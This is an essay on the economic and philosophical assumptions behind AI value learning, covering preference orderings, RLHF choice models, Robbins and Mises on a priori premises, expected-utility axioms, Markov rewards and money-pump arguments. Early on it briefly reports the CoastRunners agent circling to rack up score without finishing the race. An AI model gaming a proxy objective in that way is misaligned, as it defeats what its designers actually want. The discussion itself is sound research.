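# Rationality and ordered-preference assumptions in AI value learning

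## Choices, preferences and the objectives given to AI systems

In value learning, an AI system tries to infer what it should pursue from what people do, judge or say, instead of having a designer write its objective down. This requires assumptions about how people's wants show up in their behaviour. The usual assumptions come from economics and hold that people have limited means, can rank the options open to them, and choose the option they rank highest or one near it. Economists and philosophers have disagreed for about a century over what kind of claims these are. The disagreement matters for AI because a system that learns its objective under a false assumption then acts on that objective.

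### Why designers infer objectives

Written objectives tend to leave things out. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, cites King Midas, who asks that everything he touches turn to gold and gets exactly that. Gabriel also cites an agent that researchers trained to maximise its score in the computer game CoastRunners. The agent went in circles, scoring highly without ever finishing the race. The score was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers wanted. Gabriel worries that even an almost correct proxy can have an optimum that is disastrous by the standard of the real goal.

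In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) expect such failures to become more frequent and more serious as systems take on harder tasks, from driving cars to planning cities, at speeds that rule out constant oversight. They also explain why designers do not simply have the system copy people. A system that copies a clumsy driver drives clumsily, but one that has worked out where the driver wants to go can take a better road, or find one in a town the driver has never visited. This is the reason for the interest in inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates the goal behind observed behaviour.

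Inferring objectives from behaviour spares the designer from writing a complete list of what matters, but it still requires the designer's judgement. Somebody has to decide whose behaviour the system learns from and which conduct to leave out of the data. The designer must also decide what the behaviour is evidence of, since, as Gabriel points out, people can be mistaken in what they do and in what they believe.

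### Data, a choice model and a learned objective

Suppose a person switches off a moving robot. The button press alone has no bearing on what the robot should do tomorrow, and Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show what a designer has to add. The person could have let the robot complete its movement, but chose the movement so far followed by standing still. If people tend to choose what they rate more highly, then this person rates the interrupted movement above the completed one, and the robot can lower its estimate of the value of the movement it was about to complete.

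The example has all the parts of a value-learning inference. The press is the data. The choice model is the assumed link between what a person wants and what the person does, including errors. The learned objective is the revised estimate of what the robot should pursue. Jeon and colleagues apply the same treatment to demonstrations, physical corrections, spoken instructions and even a row of shoes by the front door, since somebody must have made the effort to line them up. In most of these cases nobody observed the options that the person turned down, so the designer supplies them. Jeon and colleagues concede that supplying the wrong options may make the estimate worse.

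Training language models on human preferences follows the same pattern. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators see a prompt with two candidate responses and pick the better one. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, describe the usual choice model, in which each annotator attaches a hidden value to each response, random noise disturbs the values, and the annotator picks the response with the higher resulting value. The learned objective is a single score for each response to a prompt, and developers train the language model to produce responses that score well.

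Even the form of that objective assumes that one score per response can represent the annotators' preferences. Dong and colleagues describe three responses for which the annotators, as a group, prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, each two times in three. No set of single scores can reproduce these preferences, because the first response would have to score higher than the second, the second higher than the third, and the third higher than the first. The reward model will still rank the responses, whether or not the group had a ranking. Each annotator may be consistent, since such a cycle can arise from pooling people who disagree.

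The same behaviour supports different conclusions under different choice models. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an observed person who is still learning how to act well. An observer might assume that the person has no regret in the long run, meaning that the average shortfall against the best fixed way of acting shrinks to zero. The observer can then identify the person's preferred action in each situation but, in general, not how the person ranks the other actions. Boltzmann rationality is a stronger assumption, under which the person is exponentially more likely to choose better options but not certain to choose the best one. It lets the observer estimate the whole reward function, with an error that depends on how often the person was in each situation. The extra knowledge comes from the observer's assumption that the person's lapses are informative.

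In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined how common economic premises are in 94 papers on value alignment published between 2016 and 2024. They judged that 82% let preferences stand in for values, 87% used utility maximisation explicitly or implicitly, and 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values. The sample came from papers citing four influential works, most of them on training from human feedback, and Smart and colleagues note that utility maximisation is an inherent part of that method. The 87% therefore describes one dominant line of work better than it describes all alignment research. The 79% is also less reliable than it looks, because pairs of readers agreed only about three times in four on whether a paper defined value.

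### Rankings, numbers and rules of behaviour

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) uses "preference" to mean a person's comparative evaluation, such as a customer's preference for coffee over tea. This preference is a state of mind, distinct from the act of ordering coffee.

A *preference ordering* is a ranking of all the options that meets two conditions. It is complete, so for any two drinks the customer either prefers one or finds them equally good. It is also transitive, so a customer who prefers coffee to tea and tea to juice also prefers coffee to juice. Completeness is a stronger condition than it seems, because a customer who knows that coffee is their favourite doesn't need to decide how tea compares with juice, and many people never do.

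A *utility function* assigns a number to each option, with higher numbers for more preferred options. Coffee might get 3, tea 2 and juice 1. If only the order matters, 90, 20 and 5 would work equally well.

A *reward function* assigns numbers to situations and actions, and the agent is assumed to maximise their sum over time. Coffee at nine in the morning and coffee at midnight can have different numbers, and the midnight coffee may also lower the rewards in the hours that follow.

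A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, such as a customer's "coffee on nine mornings out of ten, otherwise juice". It describes what the customer does but not why.

The choice model connects the customer's wants to the customer's policy, and it can predict behaviour well even if it gets that connection wrong. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A system could predict every cigarette this person smokes and still be wrong about what they value.

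### Four ways to hold a premise

Writers use the claim that "people rank their options" in at least four ways, and a fact that would refute it when used one way may not matter when it is used another way.

Some treat the assumption that preferences are ordered as an a priori premise, which needs no support from observation or experiment. The economist Lionel Robbins came close to this in the 1930s, when he treated ranked preferences as too familiar to need experimental proof. The philosopher Donald Davidson tied transitivity to meaning. He argued that we would not know what "longer than" meant if A could be longer than B, B longer than C, and C longer than A, and that we should likewise interpret "preferred to" as transitive. A coherent account of preferring one thing to another without a ranking would count against the premise in this form.

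A modeller can instead treat the assumption of ordered preferences as an idealisation that is false in detail but makes the model usable. A customer who has never compared tea with juice is then not a counterexample, but it would be a problem if the simplification distorted the conclusions people use the model to reach.

As an empirical claim, the premise says that people do rank their options, which can be tested by observing their choices. Choices that kept running in a circle while the person's circumstances and tastes stayed the same would count against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of how that might happen. Someone compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. They prefer the first box to the second for its red ball, the second to the third for its green ball, and the third to the first for its blue ball. In each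 comparison, they find the balls of the other two colours equally attractive.

Finally, the premise can be a normative assumption that a person whose choices fit no ranking has made an error, which a system serving that person should disregard. No experiment can refute this assumption, but a case where someone has good reason not to rank would count against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a possible case, a person who cannot say whether the death of two acquaintances would be worse than the death of one friend.

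If real people choose as in the ornament box example, that is evidence against the empirical claim. The normative assumption survives, because its defender can reply that these people are being irrational. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) draws a similar line between rational choice theory as a description of human behaviour and expected utility theory as a standard of rationality, and observes that most approaches to alignment rely on more than one such thesis at once. A designer can easily move between them without noticing. For example, a designer may adopt a ranking as a convenient simplification, find that the data depart from it, and then treat the departures as the user's mistakes. That last step turns the simplification into a standard of rationality, which its convenience does not justify.

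### Sam and the pastries

Sam passes a café on ten workdays and buys a pastry on seven of them. An AI assistant whose job is to improve Sam's mornings has only this record.

The assistant might conclude that Sam likes pastries and order one ahead every day. This conclusion assumes that buying a pastry expresses liking it, and the assistant must also explain the three days when Sam didn't buy one. Perhaps Sam was distracted, or the café had sold out, in which case Sam bought a pastry at every opportunity. The record includes only whether Sam bought a pastry each day, not what options Sam had.

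Or the assistant might conclude that Sam gives in to temptation. On this reading, the seven purchases are lapses and the three abstentions are successes, so a helpful assistant would suggest a different street. This conclusion depends on two premises. The first is a psychological claim that Sam has a standing wish to do without pastries, which Sam could confirm or deny if asked. The second is a normative assumption that this wish should count for more than the wish Sam acts on at the counter. Even a complete account of Sam's psychology would not settle the second. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which proposes a way to correct for biased feedback, raises the same difficulty about its own method, asking what it means to recover a person's true preference when the person expressed a different one.

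Sam may also simply be hungry on some days and not on others. In that case there is no mistake to correct or temptation to resist, and the assistant should find out whether Sam has had breakfast. The missing premise is that Sam's wants vary with a condition that nobody wrote down. Sam may still have a stable ranking if "a pastry when hungry" and "a pastry when not hungry" count as different options, but whether they do is another assumption the assistant has to make.

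Evans and colleagues tested a similar problem on computer models and fifty people. An agent in a small grid world ate at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A model that did not allow for temptation inferred that the agent preferred donuts and treated the café visit as noise. Their own model, which allowed for temptation, gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, and 54% of the human judges thought it did. The experiment shows that many people do not simply count choices, but not that they agree on the temptation reading, since 54% of fifty people is hardly distinguishable from an even split. The human judges could also see that the agent had taken a longer route to the café that avoided passing a donut shop, and Sam's assistant has no such evidence.

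A detour would also be informative about Sam, as would a note of what Sam ate at home. A longer record of purchases would not help, because seventy pastries in a hundred workdays would fit a fondness for pastries, a weakness for them and an irregular breakfast just as well as seven in ten. Which premises does the assistant need to infer an objective from Sam's purchases, and what can justify them?

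## Scarcity and ranked preferences as self-evident premises

One answer is that ordinary self-knowledge is enough to justify the premises. Anyone who has tried to fit too much into a day has put some things ahead of others, and no experiment could make them more certain that they did. Economists developed this answer to defend their own subject, mostly between the 1930s and the 1950s. If it is right, it applies to every theory of choice, including whatever theory Sam's assistant uses.

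### Postulates from everyday experience

Robbins (1935), in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, asked why economists trust the theory of prices. He argued that their confidence could not come from history. Governments that fixed prices had repeatedly met with evasion or food queues, but these episodes do not prove that the controls caused the queues or provide a safe basis for predicting the next case. Nor could their confidence come from experiments, since only a few policies had resembled controlled experiments. Yet economists believed the theory as firmly as if they had run any number of experiments.

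Robbins explained that economic theory consists of deductions from a few postulates that everyone already accepts. The theory of value rests on the fact that "individuals can arrange their preferences in an order, and in fact do so". The theory of production rests on the fact that there is more than one factor of production, meaning that inputs such as land and labour are imperfect substitutes. If they were perfect substitutes, farmers could grow all the world's corn on one acre by adding workers. The theory of economic change rests on the fact that people are unsure what will be scarce in future and have to plan around estimated probabilities. Robbins thought these postulates required no controlled experiments because they "have only to be stated to be recognised as obvious".

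Someone who can order their preferences, judging whether one experience matters more than, less than, or as much as another, can also judge how much of one good would make up for losing some of another. These judgements give the person's demand for each good in terms of the others. Prices follow from many people's demands and the supplies they hold.

Robbins also had an argument that does not depend on the premises being obvious. Some economists of his day, influenced by behaviourist psychology, wanted to drop preferences and keep only what an observer can see, such as market prices. He replied that today's price depends on what buyers expect tomorrow's price to be, and nobody can see an expectation. We understand words like "choice" and "preference" from inner experience, whereas physicists know the electron only by inference. The argument also applies to experiments on choice. A researcher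 who records that a subject chose the left-hand box has already described an arm movement as a choice between alternatives, and knows what that means from having made choices.

This is the strongest case for starting without experiments. It shows that some understanding of preference has to come before the data, but not that anyone's preferences form a complete and transitive ranking. People's inner experience does not establish such a ranking, because it also includes being unable to say which of two careers they would prefer.

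### What Robbins claimed, and when

In the 1935 text, Robbins describes the postulates as facts of experience and says this is why economics applies to the real world. The text therefore gives little support to the common view that he thought economics was a priori.

Robbins (1932), in the first edition of the *Essay*, came closer to the a priori view. The corresponding chapter starts from the definition of economics as the study of scarce means with alternative uses, and derives the theory of prices from it without listing postulates. A good has a price only if people want more of it than there is, so they must give up some uses of it, and those uses must rank below the ones they keep. A later passage refers to "our a priori deductions", but the 1935 edition drops "a priori" from the sentence. Even in 1932 the phrase described the deductions, not their starting point, because Robbins called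 scarcity a fact we know from introspection and observation.

In the second edition, Robbins also raised an objection to his own view. Suppose a researcher finds that a 1% rise in the price of herrings cuts purchases by 1.3%. Nobody would call that a law, since the figure depends on fashion, the other foods available and even the buyers' theology. The claim that people rank their ends is also only probable, so the objection is that it should be treated the same way. Robbins granted that the two differ only in degree, but answered that the difference is so great that economists may act as if it were one of kind. His answer makes the ranking premise a very well-supported generalisation about people, which can still have exceptions. A designer who applies it to one person and one set of options therefore has to consider whether that case is an exception.

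Robbins also claimed less for the ranking than his wording suggests. He wrote that economists assume transitivity in certain constructions, such as the description of a perfect equilibrium. Like perfect foresight, it is an assumption they make to study one tendency in isolation before returning to more complicated situations. Economics can still explain what happens when people want consumers to be fully satisfied but also want tariffs on the foreign goods those consumers would buy. Complete consistency may not be sensible either, because exact comparison takes time and attention that a person could put to better use. Robbins called this "the marginal utility of not bothering about marginal utility". Some later models of human error also start from scarce computation.

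He found it obvious that people put some things ahead of others, but he considered a full preference ordering, with no gaps or cycles, partly an idealisation. Value-learning methods that fit a single utility function to a person's choices need the full ordering, so his confidence in the weaker claim does not justify their assumption.

### Mises and the denial that defeats itself

Ludwig von Mises, an Austrian economist to whom Robbins acknowledged a special debt, did claim a priori certainty. In *Human Action* (1949) he set out praxeology, a science of action that begins from the axiom that human action is purposeful behaviour. He held that no observation supports the axiom and none could refute it. The philosopher Hans-Hermann Hoppe later defended the axiom by arguing that anyone who disputes it is using words to persuade somebody, and is therefore acting purposefully.

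Mises derived a ranking of ends from this axiom. In his account, a person acts only when they feel uneasy about the present situation, can picture a better one, and expect that acting will help to bring it about. The better situation is the end, and whatever the person uses to reach it is the means. Means are limited relative to their uses, since otherwise nobody would need to act with regard to them. Using a means for one end therefore leaves another end unmet. The person has ranked the end pursued above the end given up, and this ranking of ends by importance is the person's scale of values. Futerman and Block, in *A Praxeological Approach to Intentional Action*, likewise hold that value, the scale of value and scarcity all follow from the concept of action.

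Suppose the café sells pastries, soup and fruit, and Sam, who can afford only one, buys a pastry. If the purchase was an action in Mises's sense, Sam preferred the pastry to both the soup and the fruit at that moment. An observer cannot tell from this purchase how Sam ranks soup against fruit, so two of the six possible strict rankings fit the choice. The next day the pastries have sold out, and Sam buys soup instead of fruit. The observer can now infer a full ranking only by assuming that Sam's preferences did not change overnight, and nothing in the concept of action supports that assumption.

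Mises wrote that nobody may combine a choice of *a* over *b* with a later choice of *b* over *c* into one scale, because two acts never happen at the same time. If the person then chose *c* over *a*, Mises concluded that the person's valuations had changed. He regarded the scale as a tool for interpreting acts, with no existence apart from them.

This protects the derivation from counterexamples, but it leaves the ranking with almost no content, because a ranking that can change with every act is compatible with any series of choices. A fixed ranking is much more restrictive. Ten options form 45 pairs, which allow about 35 trillion patterns of strict preference between pairs, and only about 3.6 million of those patterns, roughly one in ten million, fit a ranking. People's preferences are not random patterns, so a fixed ranking may still describe many people quite well, but experiments on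 transitivity are needed to test this. A value learner needs the fixed ranking because it uses past choices to decide what to do in the future.

*Praxeology* (2025), a critique in the journal *Philosophy of the Social Sciences*, disputes the axiom itself. It argues that someone who purposefully argues against the axiom shows only that this one act has a purpose, not that everything people do has one, so Hoppe's argument doesn't prove the general claim. This reply seems decisive. The critique also argues that an AI system could produce a valid refutation without having any purposes. This is less convincing, because defenders can answer that the system only generates text and that a person who puts the argument forward is still acting.

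The critique mainly argues that the axiom is either doubtful or empty. If "purposeful" means that people consciously choose and pursue their goals, the axiom can be tested, and psychologists have gathered a good deal of evidence that people form and pursue some goals without being aware of them. If "action" simply means purposeful behaviour, the axiom is true by definition, but it leaves open how much of human behaviour counts as action. The critique compares this to defending the claim that dogs are green by defining "dog" as anything green. Under a loose enough definition, even an ant acts when it picks up one crumb out of several, because it has used means towards an end and revealed a strict preference among the crumbs. Mises distinguished people from animals by their deliberate adjustment of behaviour, but that is a psychological criterion, and he had said that praxeology did not need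 psychology.

Some of the critique's arguments, however, do not apply to Mises. One is that nobody could mentally rank an indefinite number of possible actions at every moment, but Mises did not think of the scale as a list that a person consults. This argument works better against a designer who assumes that the user has a finished ranking in mind and that enough data will reveal it.

Long (2022), in a chapter also called *Praxeology*, holds that many attacks on praxeology misunderstand what its supporters claim. There are at least two ways to repair praxeology. *What Rothbard could have done but did not do* discusses accepting that the axiom is analytic, or true because of what its words mean. The axiom then works as a convention for describing behaviour, and the charge of extreme apriorism no longer applies. López and Esfeld (2025), in *The Social Sciences and the A Priori*, argue instead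 that an observer has to take a normative stance even to identify something as an intentional action, so empirical methods alone are not enough to study such actions. Either repair might save the axiom, but neither establishes a stable ordering of preferences. The assistant could adopt the convention of describing Sam's purchases as the pursuit of ends, but it would still have to find out which ends Sam is pursuing.

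### What scarcity adds

Robbins thought that behaviour has an economic aspect when people have various ends that differ in importance, their time and means are limited, and they can put those means to alternative uses. Limited means alone are not enough. The biblical manna, for example, may have been scarce, but if nobody could exchange it or save it for later, there was nothing to decide about it.

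When the conditions do hold, choosing one option means giving up another. This is why Robbins refused to divide life into economic and non-economic activities. Robinson Crusoe can spend an hour digging potatoes or talking to his parrot. Neither activity is economic in itself, but he cannot spend the same hour on both.

Choices are informative when choosing one thing means giving up another. The assistant learns something about how Sam ranks a pastry, soup and fruit if Sam can afford only one and takes the pastry, but not if all three are free and Sam takes them all.

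But scarcity forces Sam to give something up whether or not Sam has ranked the options. Robbins's own example is a person who would like to become both a philosopher and a mathematician but learns too slowly to master both. That person will have to give up some of one or both ambitions, and might do so after weighing them or because a mathematics department happened to offer the first job. An observer who infers a ranking from the outcome is therefore assuming something that scarcity does not establish.

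Robbins partly acknowledged the gap in the second edition. He explained that he had left the differing importance of ends out of the first edition because he thought it an unnecessary refinement, and that he now listed it separately because the theory of value depends on it. Without it, he wrote, the chooser would be like the ass in the fable, stuck between two equally attractive bundles of hay. The fable exaggerates the difficulty, since a hungry person with two equally good options can just take one. An observer who sees only the choice may then record a preference that the person didn't have.

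A more basic objection is that scarcity is contingent, so no theory that depends on it can be a priori. Robbins agreed in the first edition, where he called scarcity an "empirical accident". Air usually costs nothing, and creatures with few enough wants might get everything they wanted for free. He replied on practical grounds that economists may go on assuming scarcity until every good that people want is available without price or effort.

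Mises went further, arguing that an all-powerful being would have no use for means and so would never act, which implies that anyone who does act faces some limit. Even if the argument is sound, it establishes only that some scarcity exists. Whether Sam was short of money, short of time or faced with an empty display case on a given Tuesday depends on the circumstances that day, and the assistant needs to know them to work out what Sam gave up to make the purchase.

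### Testable premises, useful premises and inexact laws

In *The Significance and Basic Postulates of Economic Theory* (1938), the economist Terence Hutchison argued that a proposition has empirical content only if it rules out some conceivable event. He thought economists had made their pure theory certain by ensuring it ruled out nothing. Suppose a theorist predicts that a person will choose the highest-ranked option if other things are equal. If the person chooses something else, the theorist can say that other things were not equal or that the ranking had changed, so no choice could refute the prediction. Hutchison wanted economists to make claims that could conceivably be tested.

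Mises's scale of values has the weakness that Hutchison described. Robbins is less exposed because he said what the world would be like if he were wrong. If all ends were equally important, conduct would be indeterminate, and if all goods were free, there would be no prices. But he relied on introspection to show that these possibilities are remote, and a person's introspection is evidence only about that person, whereas his claim is about everybody.

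Milton Friedman took a different approach in "The Methodology of Positive Economics" (1953), arguing that economists should judge their assumptions by the accuracy of the predictions that follow from them. On this view, it matters little whether a premise is obvious or even true. His example was the hypothesis that the leaves on a tree position themselves as if each were trying to get as much sunlight as it could, given where its neighbours are. Leaves do not try to do anything, but the hypothesis may correctly predict that they grow more thickly on the sunny side.

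This is a good defence of the ranking premise for a café owner deciding how many pastries to bake, but a poor one for Sam's assistant. Friedman's standard applies to predictions about the phenomena a theory is meant to explain, and the assistant needs a theory to identify what would make Sam's mornings better. Forecasting purchases does not test whether the theory does this, just as forecasting cigarette use would not test what the smoker in Evans and colleagues' example values.

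Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, objected to Friedman with the example of buying a used car. A buyer cares only about how the car will perform, but a short test drive covers only a few conditions, so it makes sense to look under the bonnet too. Likewise, someone who uses a theory in new conditions has a reason to examine its assumptions, even if only its predictions matter. Value learning is a clear case, because designers want systems to apply what they have learned to situations outside the data.

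In *The Inexact and Separate Science of Economics* (1992), Hausman also took a middle position on the status of the premises. He treats generalisations such as "people's preferences are transitive" as inexact laws, which hold when nothing interferes, although nobody can list every possible interference. Hutchison would object that this invites excuses. Hausman answered by setting conditions for accepting such a law. It must be largely reliable once we allow for known interferences, it must become more accurate as we specify them, and we must usually be able to explain its failures.

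The assistant can check these conditions. Suppose it attributes Sam's three days without a pastry to breakfast at home. If it then records Sam's breakfasts and they predict the days without a pastry, "Sam prefers a pastry when hungry" improves on the original premise. If it instead finds a new explanation each time, such as breakfast, the weather or a bad mood, and none of them predicts the next purchase, it has no reason to keep assuming a stable ranking.

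The same reasoning applies to idealisations generally. A physicist can ignore air resistance for a falling stone, but not for a feather, because the physicist knows roughly how much difference it makes in each case. The café owner can ignore Sam's distracted mornings because they make little difference to the day's total across many customers. An assistant that orders for Sam cannot treat them as harmless until it has some idea how many of Sam's choices they affect.

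### A ranking, but which ranking?

Even if every premise is true in its strongest form, it follows only that Sam has a ranking. Robbins was explicit that the theory gives no grounds for saying that people want caviare and want to be rid of carrion, let alone how strongly. It applies to egoists, altruists, ascetics and sensualists, because it takes people's valuations as data and does not try to explain them. Whether those valuations are good is outside economics as he defined it.

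If Sam's ranking is transitive and stays fixed, a few comparisons between pairs of options settle many others without further observation. But Sam has to supply those first comparisons, and they go out of date when the ranking changes. Robbins thought that anyone who wanted to help with the herring market should ignore old estimates of demand and make new ones from recent data.

One of his examples shows how much the content matters. A man buying bread may compare it only with the other things he could do with the money, or he may also care about his baker's happiness. Both motives fit the premises and can lead to the same purchase at the same price. If a competitor then offers the same bread for slightly less, a shopping assistant that assumes the first motive will switch bakers, while one that assumes the second may stay.

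## From a ranking to a utility function, in people and in AI systems

Suppose Sam ranks a pastry above soup and soup above fruit. The assistant can reserve soup now or wait for the afternoon delivery, which brings pastries on some days and only fruit on others. The ranking isn't enough to choose between these, because the better choice depends on how likely the pastries are and how much Sam prefers a pastry to soup. Economists estimate the strength of such preferences by asking people to rank gambles as well as certain outcomes. If the answers meet four conditions, they determine a utility function whose numbers reflect the relative sizes of the gaps between options as well as their order.

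### Four axioms and a number for soup

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern stated the conditions in the 1940s as axioms about lotteries. A lottery assigns probabilities to outcomes, and a sure thing is a lottery with one outcome. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) lists four axioms. Completeness and transitivity are the conditions for a preference ordering, now applied to all lotteries. Independence requires that mixing the same third option into two lotteries leaves the preference between them unchanged. If Sam prefers soup to fruit, Sam must also prefer a coin toss between soup and a pastry to the same toss between fruit and a pastry, even if the coin is biased. Continuity requires that if Sam also prefers the pastry to soup, some lottery between the pastry and fruit is exactly as good to Sam as soup.

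According to the theorem, a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks lotteries as the person does. A lottery's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

The assistant can find Sam's utility function by setting the pastry at 1 and the fruit at 0, then finding the lottery between them that Sam values the same as soup. Suppose Sam is indifferent between soup for certain and a 60% chance of a pastry with a 40% chance of fruit. The utility of soup is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, and the assistant should wait for the delivery only if the chance of pastries is above 60%. The assistant can also work out comparisons that Sam never made. A coin toss between soup and a pastry has an expected utility of 0.8, so Sam should prefer it to a 75% chance of a pastry with fruit otherwise.

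The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, like the zero on a thermometer, and a scale from 10 to 30 would put soup at 22. The relative spacing matters, though, because it determines preferences between lotteries. The numbers 3, 2, 1 and 90, 20, 5 rank coffee, tea and juice in the same order, but the first set makes tea as good as a 50% chance of coffee with juice otherwise, and the second makes it as good as an 18% chance.

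The 0.6 reflects both how much Sam likes soup and Sam's attitude to risk, so it does not measure enjoyment alone. Someone who loves pastries but dislikes uncertainty might give the same answer as someone who finds soup nearly as good. The assistant also cannot compare Sam's 0.6 with another customer's, because each person's scale has its own zero and unit.

People also violate the independence axiom. In a version of a problem that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953, many people prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the same as the first, except that an 89% chance of $1 million in both options has been replaced by an 89% chance of nothing. Under the independence axiom, a part shared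 by both options should not affect which one a person prefers, so no utility function over sums of money fits both answers. Defenders of the axiom call the answers a mistake, while critics reply that these people value certainty itself. A system that fits expected utilities to these people's choices treats the answers as a mistake, as the defenders do.

### From utilities to a sum of rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward at each step, so a designer needs a reward function and not just a utility for each final outcome. Bowling and colleagues asked when a designer can derive one from preferences. They start from preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. If the four axioms hold for lotteries over histories, every history has a utility, and a designer could define the reward at each step as the change in that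 utility. But computing that change may require remembering the whole history, and designers usually want a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest observation and action.

To express the utility of a history as a sum of rewards, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. It requires that when the same experience *t* is added to the start of two histories, the strength of the preference between them is multiplied by a factor γ(*t*), between 0 and 1, that depends only on *t*. With all five axioms, the utility of *t* followed by a history *h* is u(*t*, then *h*) = r(*t*) + γ(*t*) × u(*h*), which is the reward for *t* plus the discounted utility of *h*. Applying this formula repeatedly expresses the utility of the whole history as a sum of discounted rewards.

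Suppose *t* is a wait in the queue, with a reward of −0.2 and a factor of 0.9. Queueing and then getting a pastry has a utility of −0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.7, and queueing and then getting fruit has a utility of −0.2 + 0.9 × 0 = −0.2. The wait reduces the difference between pastry and fruit from 1 to 0.9 without reversing it.

This fifth condition fails if Sam prefers a pastry to fruit but prefers fruit to a second pastry. Adding an earlier pastry to both histories then reverses the preference, which multiplying by a factor between 0 and 1 cannot do. The designer can repair the model by including what Sam has already eaten in each observation, but this requires knowing which parts of the past matter to Sam.

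In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel and colleagues proved that no Markov reward can express some tasks in some environments. For example, a robot might pass two doors and have to turn left at both or right at both. If the reward depends only on the door and the turn, the combined total for left-left and right-right equals the combined total for left-right and right-left, because the same four rewards appear in both sums. The two correct routes therefore cannot both score higher than the two wrong ones. Abel and colleagues also found efficient algorithms that check whether a Markov reward can express a task and construct the reward if it can. Using a summed reward thus adds an assumption about what people want, and that assumption can be false of someone who satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

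### How to take money from someone with cyclic preferences

The axioms are conditions for describing someone's preferences with a utility function. Many philosophers also think that rationality requires them. The main argument is that people who violate them can end up paying money and getting nothing in return.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines a professor in 1955 whose dean has three contracts to offer: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers full to associate, and associate to assistant, because the extra prestige is worth the slightly lower pay. But they prefer assistant to full, because the difference in pay is larger. The professor starts with the full professorship and pays the dean $20 to swap it for the assistant post. They pay another $20 to swap that for the associate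 post, and another $20 to return to the full professorship. The professor ends up with the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

A professor who knew the dean's plan could avoid this. In a simpler version, only the last swap costs money. The professor can foresee that they would pay for the last swap, so accepting the second would leave them with the full professorship less $20. They prefer the assistant post to that, so they accept the first swap, refuse the second and lose nothing.

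Gustafsson responds by changing the order of the offers. The dean first offers to let the professor keep the full professorship for $20, with no further offers. If the professor refuses, the dean will offer a free swap to the associate post, and if they refuse that too, a free swap to the assistant post. The professor reasons backwards. They would accept the last offer, because they prefer assistant to full. The second offer is therefore a choice between associate and assistant, and they would take associate. So the first offer is a choice between the full professorship less $20 and the associate post, and they prefer the full professorship even at that price. They pay $20 for the post they could have kept for free by refusing every offer. In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) objected that earlier pumps of this sort assumed that someone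 who had just chosen irrationally would go on choosing rationally. The argument about the dean's offers doesn't need that assumption.

The money-pump argument assumes that preferences stay the same from one offer to the next. Mises, who took a reversed choice to mean that a person's valuations had changed, would see only a professor who kept changing their mind. The argument also assumes that nobody should knowingly pay for what they could keep for free. It does not require deans like this one to be common, because Gustafsson holds that preferences which force an irrational choice in even one possible situation are irrational in every situation.

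The argument also depends on when two outcomes count as the same. Gustafsson discusses someone who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering. These preferences don't form a cycle if staying at home as a coward and staying at home for other reasons are different outcomes. But if any difference could make outcomes distinct, no series of choices would violate transitivity. Gustafsson treats two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. The axiom is therefore less formal than it looks, because applying it to Sam requires judging which differences Sam may reasonably care about.

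### Why the argument does not force completeness

A person with no preference between two options may be indifferent between them or have what philosophers call a preferential gap. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) illustrates the difference with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If the person is indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg should make them prefer the egg. If they still have no preference, they have a preferential gap, and the options are incommensurable for them. The completeness axiom allows indifference but rules out preferential gaps.

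A person can choose between the egg and the album by tossing a coin, without coming to prefer either one. Some writers have nonetheless thought that completeness needs no argument. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, held that agents must have complete and transitive preferences to be capable of choosing actions. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) mentions the common defence of completeness that people do, in the end, make choices.

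The economist Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that without completeness, a utility function still exists but works in one direction only. If the person prefers the egg to the album, the egg has a higher number, but a higher number no longer implies a preference. Later theorists restored the lost information by using several utility functions, so that a person prefers one option to another only if it scores higher on all of them. If the egg scores 5 and the album 4 on one function, and the egg scores 4 and the album 5 on another, the person has no preference. If adding a dollar to the egg raises its score by 0.01 on both functions, the person still has no preference. *Constructive Decision Theory* lists Aumann among several authors who argued that rationality does not require completeness, going back to the statistician Leonard Savage.

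A money pump against gaps might begin with an offer to swap the egg for the album. The owner has no preference between them and might agree. They might then agree to pay a dollar to swap the album back for the egg, which would leave them a dollar worse off than at the start. Unlike the professor, they could have refused either swap without going against any preference. Thornley suggests a rule of never choosing anything they like less than an option they have already turned down. An owner who followed this rule after giving up the egg for the album would keep the album.

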